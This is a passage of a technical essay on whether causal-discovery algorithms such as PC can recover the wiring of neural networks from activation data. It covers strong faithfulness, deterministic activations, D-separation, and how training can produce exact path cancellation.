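With λ = 0, strong faithfulness is ordinary faithfulness. With any fixed λ above zero, algorithms such as PC are uniformly consistent without modification. If the number of variables is fixed, λ can also shrink with the sample size n, at a rate of about 1/√n. So strong faithfulness at λ = 1/√n is roughly the condition under which n samples are enough.

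The assumption excludes weak arrows as well as near-cancellations. Zhang and Spirtes therefore also propose a milder assumption, the k-Constraint, under which the size of every partial correlation between two variables is at least k times the size of the direct effect between them. A small correlation then implies a small direct effect. Arrows can be arbitrarily weak, but an algorithm must sometimes return "no conclusion" to be uniformly consistent. The k-Constraint does not help much with path cancellation. With a13 = −0.99 in the running example, the direct effect is −0.70 in standardised units and the correlation is 0.007, so the constraint holds only if k is no more than about 0.01.

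### How much of parameter space is near a violation

The parameters that violate strong faithfulness have positive volume, because each surface on which an independence holds exactly lies inside a slab on which it nearly holds. In the running example with a12 = a23 = 1, the correlation between X1 and X3 is at most 0.1 in absolute value for any a13 between −1.142 and −0.858. Uhler and colleagues set out to measure this volume for linear models in which every noise term has variance 1 and every coefficient is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

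The slabs fill more of the space as graphs grow, for two reasons. Graphs with more variables have more independence statements and so more surfaces. They also have more paths, which raise the degree of the polynomials, so the surfaces can curve more and have a larger area.

Uhler and colleagues give lower bounds on the share of parameters that violate strong faithfulness for three kinds of graph with p nodes. In a tree, a single path joins any two nodes, and all arrows point away from the root. In a ring, the edges form one loop if we ignore the direction of the arrows. In a bipartite graph of the kind they study, one source has arrows to p − 2 middle nodes, and each of these has an arrow to a single sink. For ten nodes, the bounds give:

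| Graph | Lower bound | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 − (1−λ)^(p−1) | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| Ring | 1 − (1−λ)^(p+(p−1)(p−2)/2) | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Bipartite | 1 − (1−λ)^((p−2)(2^(p−3)+1)) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

They also simulated 10,000 random graphs of no special shape for each setting. In sparse graphs with ten nodes and an average of two neighbours per node, the share of violations was nearly 1 at λ = 0.1, about 0.9 at λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 at λ = 0.001. The share rose with the number of nodes and the density of the graph.

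PC mainly needs partial correlations to exceed λ only between neighbouring variables and between variables that share a neighbour, for conditioning sets no larger than the greatest number of neighbours of any node. When Uhler and colleagues counted only the correlations between neighbours, the share of violations in random graphs fell slightly, mostly in sparse ones. For bipartite graphs, the lower bound stays the same. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) reports a more promising result. In its simulations, near-violations of ordinary faithfulness were also very common, but near-violations of a weaker condition were rare. A cautious variant of PC based on the weaker condition made almost no false discoveries, while the standard algorithms made errors.

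### Why parallel paths are the bad case

The bipartite graph has the shape of a small neural network with one input, one hidden layer and one output. The exponent in its bound more than doubles with each added hidden unit, because it counts the ways a dependence can vanish. Each of the graph's 2(p−2) weights can be close to zero. Each of the p−2 hidden units can also appear independent of the input after conditioning on the output and a subset of the other hidden units. There are 2^(p−3) such subsets, and each one except the full set gives a new curved surface on which the dependence vanishes. The total is 2(p−2) + (p−2)(2^(p−3) − 1), which is the exponent in the table.

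The smallest case has two hidden units, X2 and X3, between an input X1 and an output X4. Working out the partial correlation shows that X1 and X2 are independent given X4 when

a12·(1 + a34²) = a13·a24·a34.

This holds if a12 is ½ and the other three weights are 1. Conditioning then opens a path through X3 that exactly offsets the direct arrow. The same kind of cancellation occurs in the three-variable model with all coefficients equal to 1. PC would delete the arrow, although its weight is far from small.

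PC can miss strong effects as well as weak ones, which may not matter to someone who wants a simple picture of a network. Uhler and colleagues repeated their simulations with every weight at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. For trees, the share of violations fell a lot. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so no other path can offset its effect, and a path of three arrows with weights of at least 0.5 contributes at least 0.125 in absolute value. The share fell less for rings and hardly at all for bipartite graphs.

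Large weights do not prevent cancellation in a bipartite graph because their products can still have opposite signs. Suppose a ten-node graph has one input, eight hidden units and one output, and every weight is 1 or −1. The total effect of the input on the output is a sum of eight products, each 1 or −1. If the signs are random, four products are positive and four negative in 70 of 256 cases, so the effect is exactly zero 27% of the time. If the weights instead vary in magnitude between 0.75 and 1, exact cancellations disappear but near-cancellations remain. The bipartite bound does not count these cancellations between input and output, since all its curved surfaces concern an input and a hidden unit.

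The bound is also weak in the other direction. Its proof adds up the slabs on the assumption that they overlap no more than independent events do. This assumption is correct for the flat slabs, where a single weight is near zero, but Uhler and colleagues give no separate argument for the curved ones. However, they report that the formula matched their simulations of bipartite graphs very well, so I would trust it as an approximation.

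### Are activation samples cheap enough?

One reply is that small correlations matter little in a network, because samples of its activations are almost free. We can test this reply by setting λ = 1/√n and asking how many samples bring each lower bound down to 10%:

| Graph | 10 nodes | 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 7,400 | 33,000 |
| Ring | 190,000 | 3.3 million |
| Bipartite | 96 million | 500 trillion |

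A computer that recorded a million independent inputs per second would need about a minute and a half to collect enough samples for the bipartite graph with 10 nodes, and 16 years for the one with 20. At λ = 0.0001, which corresponds to 100 million samples, the bound for 20 nodes is almost 1. Each additional hidden unit multiplies the required sample by slightly more than four. A graph of this shape with 64 nodes, the number of features in the causal concept graphs described earlier, would need about 10^42 samples. Uhler and colleagues state the same limit as a requirement that the number of nodes in such a graph grow more slowly than log n.

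So the reply works for small or tree-like graphs, and it fails for wide ones by a margin that faster computers won't close. The calculation is rough, however, and several of its omissions make the problem look easier than it is:

- Setting λ = 1/√n ignores constants. Requiring a correlation to be two standard errors from zero multiplies the sample by four. For graphs that grow with the sample, the usual threshold is √(d·log p/n), where d is the largest number of neighbours of any node. For the 20-node bipartite graph, this multiplies the sample by 54.
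- Activations at neighbouring positions in the same text are not independent samples, so a million tokens contain less information than a million separate inputs.
- At 500 trillion samples, the threshold is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. That is smaller than the relative rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, so rounding could create or hide correlations of this size.

However, a single small partial correlation among millions is enough to violate strong faithfulness, and the violation may cause only one wrong edge in an otherwise correct graph. How often the condition fails is therefore not a measure of how many edges are wrong.

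The assumptions about the weights and the noise could change the answer in either direction. Trained weights are not uniform draws from −1 to 1. All the surfaces pass through the point where every weight is zero, so Uhler and colleagues expect more violations if the weights cluster near zero, as in a Gaussian distribution, and fewer if they lie near the ends of the range. If the range is −r to r, λ/r replaces λ in the bounds, so weights ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many samples. The assumption of unit noise is harder to adjust for, because a hidden unit in a network with fixed weights has no independent noise.

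Knowing the order of the variables makes a much larger difference than any of these corrections. Every curved surface in the bipartite count comes from a test that conditions on the output, and those tests are unnecessary if we know that the output comes last. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm infers that a variable is downstream, leaves it out of later conditioning sets, and so never runs the one test that would have misled it. If we know the whole order, the remaining danger is a weight too small to detect. With 20 nodes and 36 weights, the chance that at least one weight is below 0.0001 in absolute value is about 0.4%. Interventions also help. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proves that, for linear models, a comparable λ-condition for interventions fails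 on a strictly smaller set of parameters.

### Where the surfaces cross themselves

More data shrink the slabs, but not all slabs shrink at the same rate. Near a *singularity*, a point where a surface crosses itself or is otherwise not smooth, a slab is much thicker than elsewhere. Lin, Uhler and colleagues (2012), in *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing*, show that for small λ the share of parameters in a slab is approximately

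C·λ^ℓ·(−ln λ)^(m−1),

where C is a constant and the worst singularity determines ℓ and m. A smooth surface has ℓ = m = 1, so the share is proportional to λ. Three of their examples, for parameters x and y between −1 and 1, show how much singularities matter:

| Polynomial | Share where its absolute value is at most λ | At λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| x | λ | 0.01 |
| xy | λ − λ·ln λ | 0.06 |
| x²y³ | 3λ^(1/3) − 2λ^(1/2) | 0.45 |

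When a dependence runs along a single path, it is proportional to a product like these, so it is small if any weight on the path is small. In a chain of p nodes, the dependence between the two ends is proportional to the product of p − 1 weights, and the logarithm appears to the power p − 2. In a star, where one root has an arrow to every other node, no product has more than two weights, and the power is 1. This explains why Lin and colleagues found more violations in simulated chains than in simulated stars, though both are trees with the same number of arrows.

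The slowest rate they found among graphs of up to four nodes was for a small layered network, in which two inputs feed one hidden unit and the hidden unit feeds one output. Given the output, the dependence between the inputs is proportional to a13·a23·a34², and the share of violations shrinks only as √λ. With λ = 1/√n, cutting that share to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for a smooth surface. The bottleneck makes the dependence fragile, so widening the network with more hidden units or outputs brings ℓ back to 1, but lengthening it into a chain of single units does not.

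Fully connected graphs have no such singularities. Lin and colleagues checked this by computer for up to six nodes, and Draisma (2018), in *Partial correlation hypersurfaces in Gaussian graphical models*, proved it for any number. This is compatible with the finding that dense graphs have more violations, because the two results concern different ranges of λ. In the simulations with ten nodes, the fully connected graph had fewer violations than the chain as λ approached zero, but more at λ = 0.001. A dense graph has very many surfaces, and until λ is tiny, their number matters more than the absence of singularities. More data therefore eventually help at the best possible rate for dense networks, but only at sample sizes that may be unattainable.

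### Nonlinear models

All of these calculations are for linear models, but Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on nonlinear ones in *Since Faithfulness Fails*. They drew random graphs and set each variable to a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. Each function was a randomly initialised neural network with two hidden layers of eight units. They estimated λ for each dataset as the threshold on partial rank correlations that best distinguished d-separated pairs from the rest. With six nodes and an average of one neighbour per node, only about half of the models were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1.

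To see how this affects causal discovery, they built a method that was too slow for practical use but avoided most other sources of error. For 90 datasets with five variables, they trained separate networks for each variable and each possible set of parents, and scored every possible graph. The method recovered 6 of the 90 graphs from 80 samples, 26 from 250, 34 from 2,500 and 35 from 8,000. Even with 8,000 samples, it got almost a quarter of the edges wrong on average. The estimated λ was around 0.2 where 20 samples were enough, and always below 0.05 where the method needed 8,000.

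They also tested four existing neural methods on 90 models with ten variables. All four score graphs by how well they fit the data, so the difficulty is not limited to independence tests. The methods made fewer errors on models with a higher estimated λ (rank correlation −0.46). Larger samples did not help consistently. DiBS, one of the best methods, stopped improving at around 800 samples, which suggests that these methods also have problems that more data would not fix.

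The correlation of −0.46 does not fully support Olko and colleagues' conclusion that violations of faithfulness directly undermine these methods, because a low λ tends to occur with dense graphs, which may be hard to recover for other reasons. The estimates of λ are also noisy. For estimates below 0.01, the standard deviation across repeated samples from the same model was about 70% of the mean. The small networks that generated the data had random weights, so the experiments measure how often near-violations arise by chance. Training might make them rarer or more common.

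## Activations as deterministic functions of the input

The input and the weights determine the value of each hidden unit in a trained network, so the unit has no noise term of its own. This undermines premises P1 and P2 of the measure-zero argument, regardless of how training changes the weights.

### A chain that no weights make faithful

Suppose an input x feeds a hidden unit h = f(x), and h feeds an output y = g(h). Once x is fixed, h is constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so h and y are independent given x. But the graph contains the arrow h → y, which no conditioning set can block, so faithfulness fails. This holds for any f and g, so no weight setting is faithful and P2 is false.

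P1 also fails if x is continuous. The pairs (x, h) all lie on the curve h = f(x), which has zero area, so they have no joint density. If the variables are discrete, a density exists, but every conditional probability is 0 or 1. Such probability tables lie on the boundary of the parameter space in Meek's theorem and have measure zero there, so the theorem allows them as exceptions, and a noise-free network is always one of these exceptions.

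*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows what PC does with a chain X → Y → Z in which only Y is deterministic. PC deletes the edge between Y and Z because they are independent given X, and the edge between X and Z because they are independent given Y. This leaves Z with no edges. The error is detectable because PC's first round of tests showed that Z depends on both X and Y, whereas the path cancellation in the running example left no such evidence.

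If Z is also deterministic and both functions are invertible, all three variables carry the same information, so every pair is independent given the third. The PC algorithm then deletes the first two edges it tests and keeps the last, so its output depends on the order of columns in the data file.

These results assume a perfect independence test. In a linear network, the partial correlation of h and y given x is 0/0, so the value the software reports depends on rounding error. In a nonlinear network, partial correlation can fail to detect that h and y are independent given x. If h = |x| and x is symmetric around zero, x and h are uncorrelated, so adjusting for x leaves h and y correlated. PC then keeps the edge from h to y, but only because the test does not measure conditional independence. PC also wrongly deletes the edge from x to h.

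### Constraints between activations

Leaving x out of the graph does not remove the problem if other nodes can stand in for it. Given all the activations in one layer of a simple feedforward network, every later activation is constant. Many smaller sets of activations also obey exact equations:

| Where | Exact relation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | new total = old total + component's output | any two fix the third |
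| Neuron block in GPT-2 small | 3,072 neurons each take a weighted sum of the same 768 numbers | 768 of the sums usually fix the other 2,304 |
| Layer normalisation | values sum to zero before learned rescaling | all but one fix the last |
| Softmax | probabilities sum to one | all but one fix the last |
| Sparse autoencoder with 13 active features | the number of active features is constant | knowing which of the others are active settles the last |

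Constraints among few variables matter most to PC, which starts with small conditioning sets and may never condition on 767 variables. For example, in one coordinate of the residual stream, the new total r1 is the sum of the old total r0 and a component's output m. Suppose a later neuron n takes r1 as input. PC correctly removes any edges between n and r0 or m, because n is independent of each given r1. It then conditions on r0 and m together, which makes r1 constant, so it wrongly deletes the edge from r1 to n as well.

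Over a thousand text prompts, a neuron with a smooth activation function will probably never take exactly the same value twice. Its exact value therefore identifies the prompt, which determines every other activation, so any two activations are independent given the exact value of any third. Practical tests avoid this conclusion by treating nearby values as alike, but their results then depend on how close values must be to count as nearby.

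### Dependence that no pair of variables shows

Faithfulness can also fail when variables are dependent jointly but not in pairs. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) gives an example in which X and Z are independent fair coins and Y is their exclusive-or (1 if exactly one of them is 1), flipped with probability p < ½. Because Z is a fair coin, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of X, so X and Y are independent. Z and Y are independent for the same reason. PC therefore deletes all three edges in its first round, although X and Z both cause Y.

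No paths cancel here, since only one leads from X to Y. The dependence appears when we look at all three variables together: they all equal 1 with probability p/4, whereas under independence the probability would be 1/8. Marx and colleagues also give a continuous version, in which X and Z are standard normal and Y has an exponentially distributed magnitude and the sign of X·Z.

A small network can compute exclusive-or without noise as

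Y = max(0, X + Z) − 2·max(0, X + Z − 1).

If we include the two hidden units in the graph, two paths lead from X to Y, but they don't cancel on any input. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1 when Z = 0 and lowers it by 1 when Z = 1. The effect averages to zero because the two values of Z are equally common.

With the noise coin E, the example satisfies P1 and P2 but not P3. An experimenter who fills in templates at random, as Wang and colleagues did, may well set the probabilities to exactly ½. Unbalancing the dataset fixes this. In the noise-free network, if Z is 1 on 60% of inputs, Y is 1 on 60% of the inputs with X = 0 but only 40% of those with X = 1, which reveals the edge from X to Y. Revealing the edge from Z to Y requires an imbalance in X.

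Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness, under which a dependence between one variable and a pair of others also counts as evidence of an edge. They prove that a triple like this one contains a collider if no other variables account for the dependence. But the data can't identify which variable is the collider, because X is also the exclusive-or of Y and Z, up to noise. Larger versions of the example violate even this weaker assumption. Dan Geiger and Pearl (1990), in *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Independence and Their Application to Bayesian Networks*, use a variable that is the sum, modulo 2, of any number of fair coins. With three coins, the sum is independent of every pair, so only a test of all four variables reveals the connection.

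### D-separation

D-separation, with a capital D, extends the graphical rule to cover deterministic variables. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Identifying Independence in Bayesian Networks*, define it for graphs that mark some variables as functions of their parents. Geiger and Pearl (1988), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, had already stated the criterion under the name ID-separation. A set S *determines* a variable if the variable is in S, or if it is a noise-free function of parents that S determines. S D-separates A from B if every path between them meets one of two conditions:

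- S blocks the path in the ordinary sense.
- S determines some node on the path that is not itself in S. The node can be A or B.

In the chain x → h → y, x determines h, so x D-separates h from y, and the two are indeed independent given x. D-separation identifies every independence that follows from the graph and the list of deterministic variables alone, but a particular function can create others. If h = 2x, for example, then h also determines x, which D-separation does not take into account because it only uses the fact that parents determine their children.

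We could replace faithfulness with the assumption that every independence in the data corresponds to a D-separation. PC would then have to ignore any test in which the conditioning set determines one of the two variables tested, because they are conditionally independent whether or not they are connected. This precaution is not sufficient. Suppose h = f(x) has two noisy effects, y1 and y2. Given x, h is constant, so y1 and y2 are independent. If PC conditions on x before trying h, it records {x} as the set that separates y1 from y2. Because h is not in that set, PC's orientation rule makes h a collider, reversing the arrows from h to y1 and y2.

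If the graph of a network includes the input x, then x determines every activation and D-separates every pair of activations. Any test that conditions on x is therefore uninformative, and so is any test of later activations that conditions on a whole layer.

### Algorithms for deterministic relations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, start from the D-separation assumption and add a preference for simple graphs. They assume that the graphs satisfying the Markov condition with the fewest arrows form a single class, indistinguishable by independence tests, and that the true graph is in it. A search through all graphs can then find that class, but it is slow. Their faster method, DGES, has three phases:

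1. Find each minimal *deterministic cluster*, a smallest set of variables in which the others fix one member.
2. Build a graph greedily, adding and removing arrows to improve a score. If an independence arises only because some variables determine others, treat it as a dependence. This keeps the true connections, along with some superfluous ones.
3. Search exhaustively among the clusters and their neighbours to remove the superfluous arrows.

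For the residual sum, the preference for few arrows can help identify the true graph. If n = a·r1 + noise, we can also write n = a·r0 + a·m + noise, but that takes two arrows into n instead of one, so the preference selects the true graph. If n depends directly on both r0 and r1, however, we can rewrite it in terms of any two of r0, m and r1. Every version needs two arrows, so the preference can't distinguish between them.

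The guarantee for DGES therefore requires that a variable have fewer parents in a cluster than the cluster's size minus one, so it can have no parents in a cluster of two. This excludes the chain X → Y → Z with Y = f(X), which Li and colleagues use to introduce the problem. The graph Y ← X → Z fits the chain's data equally well with the same number of arrows. Li and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes, and their guarantee does not cover arrows inside a cluster. In a noise-free network whose graph includes the input, every activation belongs to a cluster, so the guarantee covers no arrows.

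In simulations where only some variables were deterministic, DGES and the exhaustive search generally beat an ordinary greedy search and a version of PC adapted to determinism. Li and colleagues also applied DGES to US census data on 3,000 people, in which one income variable was a constant multiple of another. PC found no arrows between the two incomes and age, sex or occupation, while DGES found three. But because the two incomes carry the same information, we cannot tell from the data which of them an arrow should connect to.

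The clusters are also hard to detect. The version in the causal-learn library looks for zero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which indicate exact linear relations. This would find a residual sum or the constraint that softmax outputs sum to one, but not the relation between a neuron and its inputs if the activation function is curved.

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) also allows hidden common causes. In its models, every variable is a linear combination of independent sources, and each effect must contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. With independent x1 and x2, the sum x3 = x1 + x2 meets this condition, but h = 2x does not. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering all the arrows and their strengths, assuming a separate method can recover how the sources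 mix. This is possible when the sources are non-Gaussian, for example. The results could apply to sums in the residual stream, but attention and neuron blocks are nonlinear.

*Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) infers the causal direction between two nonlinearly related variables by assuming that the function from cause to effect carries no information about the distribution of the cause. I would not rely on that assumption for a trained network, because training fits the function to the distribution of its inputs.

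### Leaving out the input

Instead of adapting the algorithm, one can choose variables that are not deterministic functions of one another. If the graph omits the input, variation in the input can act as noise. Suppose the input consists of three independent numbers, and X1, X2 and X3 in the running example each receive a different one. These numbers then serve as e1, e2 and e3, although the network itself is noise-free. This restores P1 and P2, so the measure-zero theorem applies.

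In real networks, a unit rarely receives an input that no other unit receives, and an input that two units share is a hidden common cause. Let two units in the first layer be h1 = w11·u1 + w12·u2 and h2 = w21·u1 + w22·u2, where u1 and u2 are independent inputs with variance 1. Their covariance is w11·w21 + w12·w22, which is usually not zero, although neither unit affects the other. PC assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it puts an edge between them.

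The results of Boeken and colleagues on unmeasured variables use a graph called the latent projection, which keeps only the measured variables and joins two of them with a double-headed arrow if an unmeasured variable causes both. Their proof starts from a full model that is typically faithful, and a noise-free network is not. But the main argument depends only on the densities of the measured variables, so it still holds if the chosen activations satisfy P1 and P2 among themselves. Activations that include a whole layer and the next one, for example, can't satisfy both.

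Even then, the theorem may be of little use. If every unit depends on the whole input, the latent projection has a double-headed arrow between every pair of units, so it implies no independences. For typical parameters, the activations then have no independences either. FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes, would connect every pair of units and leave the direction of every edge undecided.

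The effects of hidden common causes can also cancel. If h1 = u1 + u2 and h2 = u1 − u2, where u1 and u2 are independent with unit variance, the covariance of h1 and h2 is 1 − 1 = 0. With many independent inputs of equal variance, the correlation between two such units is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. For random directions in 768 dimensions, that cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so near-violations of faithfulness are common among these pairs even before training.

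### Adding noise to the activations

An experimenter can instead add independent noise to each unit. Let h = x + σ·ε1 and y = h + σ·ε2, where x, ε1 and ε2 are independent with variance 1. The partial correlation of h and y given x is now 0.71 for any nonzero σ. The partial correlation of x and h given y is also close to 0.71 for small σ, and that of x and y given h is zero, so PC recovers the chain but not the directions of its edges.

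The noise must pass through the network. If one adds a little noise only to the recorded values of a noise-free chain with x = h = y, each pair has a partial correlation of about 0.5 given the third, and PC keeps all three edges. When the noise passes through the network, all the evidence for the arrow from h to y comes from ε1. The experimenter generated ε1 and could check whether y responds to it. This would be a randomised experiment and would not require faithfulness.

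With Gaussian noise and smooth activation functions, P2 is usually easy to satisfy, because one can set most of the weights to zero and look for a dependence in the simpler network that remains. P1 is plausible but needs checking, because the joint distribution of a nonlinear network is generally not in the exponential families for which Boeken and colleagues established it.

P1 can fail despite the noise if the units are ReLUs, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. Let h = max(0, w·x + b) + noise, with x between −1 and 1. If b is below −|w|, the first term is zero for every x, so h is independent of x although the graph has an arrow from x to h. If w and b are uniform between −1 and 1, this happens for a quarter of parameter values. The unfaithful parameters therefore have positive volume, and the theorem fails.

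Noise does nothing for P3 either, because the paths in a noisy network can still cancel exactly.

The altered network is also a different system. Small noise leaves the wiring unchanged, so an arrow found in the noisy network usually exists in the original, but larger noise can push units into ranges they never normally reach. Boeken and colleagues measure change by total variation, under which even tiny Gaussian noise is the largest possible change, because the unit almost never takes its original value. Their proof instead mixes the original network with a faithful one, so that each unit follows the faithful network's rule with a small probability λ and its own rule otherwise. But with 1,000 units and λ = 1%, every unit would follow its own rule in only about one run in 23,000.

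### Using a few coarse features

Another option is to study a few features that summarise many activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural (S), whether some internal feature marks it as plural (H), and whether the model produces a plural verb (Y). Each feature leaves out much of what the network computes, and the omitted variation acts as noise. If all the entries in the features' conditional probability tables lie strictly between 0 and 1, the tables satisfy P1 and P2, and Meek's theorem applies to them. P3 would then have to hold for the tables, which random weights don't guarantee.

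If the model performs the task perfectly, the relationships are deterministic again, because S, H and Y are always equal. Suppose instead that H differs from S, and Y from H, on 1% of inputs each. The correlation between H and Y given S is then 0.70, but only the errors provide evidence of it. A thousand prompts contain about ten on which H differs from S. If the error rate were 0.01%, it would take 100,000 prompts to get that many.

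Coarse features can also break the Markov condition. Let x be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, let h = x, and let y be 1 if h = 4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose we don't record h itself, only a feature H that is 1 if h exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. Among inputs with H = 1, y is 0 if x = 3 and 1 if x = 4, so x and y are dependent given H. PC then keeps an edge between x and y, although x affects y only through h.

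Overwriting H is also ambiguous. Setting h to either 3 or 4 makes H equal to 1, but only 4 makes y equal to 1. An arrow from H to y therefore doesn't represent a definite effect until someone specifies which value of h to use.

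## Whether training reaches exact cancellation

A network's initial weights satisfy premise P3, but training moves them towards lower loss. If the loss is lowest exactly where two paths cancel, the trained weights may end up on the cancellation surface. A network with two adjustable weights is small enough to check by hand.

### A network that learns to cancel

Let A and S be independent standard normal variables, and let S be the target. A hidden unit with fixed weights computes h = A + S. The output is

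o = v·h + u·A = (u + v)·A + v·S,

so A acts on it along two paths, one direct and one through h. The expected squared error is

E[(o − S)²] = (u + v)² + (v − 1)².

Its only minimum is at v = 1 and u = −1, where o = h − A = S. The direct path has effect −1 and the path through h has effect 1. This is the running example with a12 = a23 = 1 and a13 = −1, except that S is the noise in the middle variable and the last variable has no noise. PC would delete the edge between A and the output.

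The cancellation arises because the target is independent of A, but the output receives S only mixed with A. More generally, if a network fits its target perfectly, its output equals the target and is therefore independent of everything the target is independent of, however the network is wired.

Statisticians call a variable like A a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to subtract the baseline. Age then affects the prediction both directly and through blood pressure, and the two effects cancel. Training fits the weights to the data, so this cancellation doesn't require a coincidence in the data. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), one feature is a1·signal + d1·distractor and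 the other is d2·distractor. The best weights are 1/a1 and −d1/(a1·d2), which remove the distractor for any nonzero coefficients.

These papers warn against taking a large weight to mean that a feature is informative. Causal discovery risks the opposite mistake of taking a zero correlation to mean that there is no arrow. Preprocessing does not reliably avoid the problem. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests several ways of decorrelating the features, and only one, partial regression, removes the suppressor from the best classifier.

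Noise makes the cancellation less exact. Suppose the direct path carries A plus independent noise of variance 0.1. The best weights are then v = 0.917 and u = −0.833, and A has a correlation of 0.087 with the output. About 1,000 samples are enough to detect this correlation with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that is standard in training, has a similar effect. Adding 0.01·(u² + v²) to the loss and setting the derivatives to zero gives

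1.01·u + v = 0 and u + 2.01·v = 1,

so v = 0.980 and u = −0.971. The correlation between A and the output is now about 0.0099, which takes roughly 80,000 samples to detect with the same power. For a small decay coefficient μ, the correlation is approximately μ, so the necessary sample grows as 1/μ². At μ = 0.0001 it is nearly 800 million. Decay therefore makes this network faithful in the strict sense, but leaves it close to a violation.

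### Cancelled and removed edges

Now let training adjust the hidden unit too, so that h = a·A + s·S. The loss becomes

(v·a + u)² + (v·s − 1)²,

which is zero wherever v·s = 1 and u = −v·a. These are two equations in four weights, so the minima form a two-dimensional surface. On the part of the surface where a = 0, u is also zero and A has no influence on anything. Everywhere else on the surface, both of A's paths are present and cancel.

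An edge is *removed* if its weight is zero. A set of edges is *cancelled* if their weights are not zero but the effects along the paths through them sum to zero. In both cases A is independent of the output, and PC deletes the edge between them. This is correct after removal, because the true graph no longer has A's arrows and the independence is faithful to that graph. It is wrong after cancellation, because the output will depend on A through u if someone overwrites h with a constant.

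We can see which of the two training produces by holding v and s at 1, which makes the loss (a + u)². Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes a and u at the same rate, −2(a + u), so a − u stays constant. If the weights start at a = 0.5 and u = 0.1, they end at 0.2 and −0.2. They would both end at zero only if they started exactly equal, which has probability zero for a random start.

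The same is true when all four weights can change. Gradient flow maps each starting point to the minimum it reaches from there. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) shows that, at the surface of minima, the derivative of this map is the projection onto the surface's tangent space. The minimum reached from a random start therefore has a probability density over the whole surface, and the line where a = 0 has probability zero.

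Gradient flow could also get stuck at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not minimal. In the example, the saddles form a line on which s, u and v are all zero. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids such saddles, even when they are not isolated points. So without weight decay, training almost surely converges to a network in which both paths are present and cancel exactly, although the measure-zero theorem gives such networks probability zero when the weights are random.

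Adding weight decay of 0.01·(a² + s² + u² + v²) to the loss changes where training ends. For any v and s, the terms that involve a and u are smallest when both a and u are zero. The loss is therefore lowest at a = u = 0 and v = s = ±0.995, which removes both paths.

It can take a long time to get there. In the version with v = s = 1, decay of 0.01 on a and u makes their sum shrink at a rate of 4.02 and their difference at a rate of only 0.02. One unit of time corresponds to 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01:

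| Time | a | u | a + u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.201 | −0.191 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.181 | −0.181 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 0.074 | −0.074 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| 250 | 0.001 | −0.001 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The paths cancel about 200 times faster than they disappear. If training stops at time 5, the network still has two substantial paths, but no sample of feasible size would reveal that A is connected to the output. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) describes the same two phases in chains of linear layers. The weights first move to the surface of minima, and then weight decay moves them along it.

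### When training removes paths

*How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (Zhou and Ge, 2024) proves a removal result for a wider class of networks. A large "student" network with one layer of ReLU units is trained to imitate a small "teacher" network of the same kind. Two student units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights have no joint effect on the output, so reducing the error does not require them to shrink. Weight decay pushes both toward zero, because the pair adds to the penalty without lowering the error. By the end of training, every student unit either points in the same direction as a teacher unit or has vanished. The proof requires Gaussian inputs and a special three-stage training procedure in which decay gradually falls to zero.

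Weight decay can have a lasting effect even if it stops before training ends. In a matrix-recovery experiment in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025), switching decay off after 2,500 steps brought the solution closer to the sparse ground truth than keeping it on throughout.

Noise in the gradients can also remove paths. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, trained networks on targets that depend on only some of the inputs. Gradient descent on the full dataset often left sizeable first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, shrank those weights towards zero and fitted the target about as well. The effect grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

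Later layers may not use the units that carry an irrelevant input, so the surviving weights are not necessarily evidence of cancellation. This happens in the diagonal networks for which Beneventano and colleagues prove some of their results, where nothing can cancel because each input has only one path to the output.

For SGD to keep removing paths after the loss has converged, the gradients must stay noisy. They don't in the example above, because the error is zero on every input once the weights reach the surface of minima. With random noise in the labels, however, Li, Wang and Arora show that SGD drifts along the surface towards points where the loss is less sharply curved, over a number of steps proportional to the inverse square of the learning rate. They measure curvature by the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In the example this is

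2·(1 + 2v² + 1/v² + a²),

which is smallest at a = 0. So label noise eventually removes both of A's paths, as decay does.

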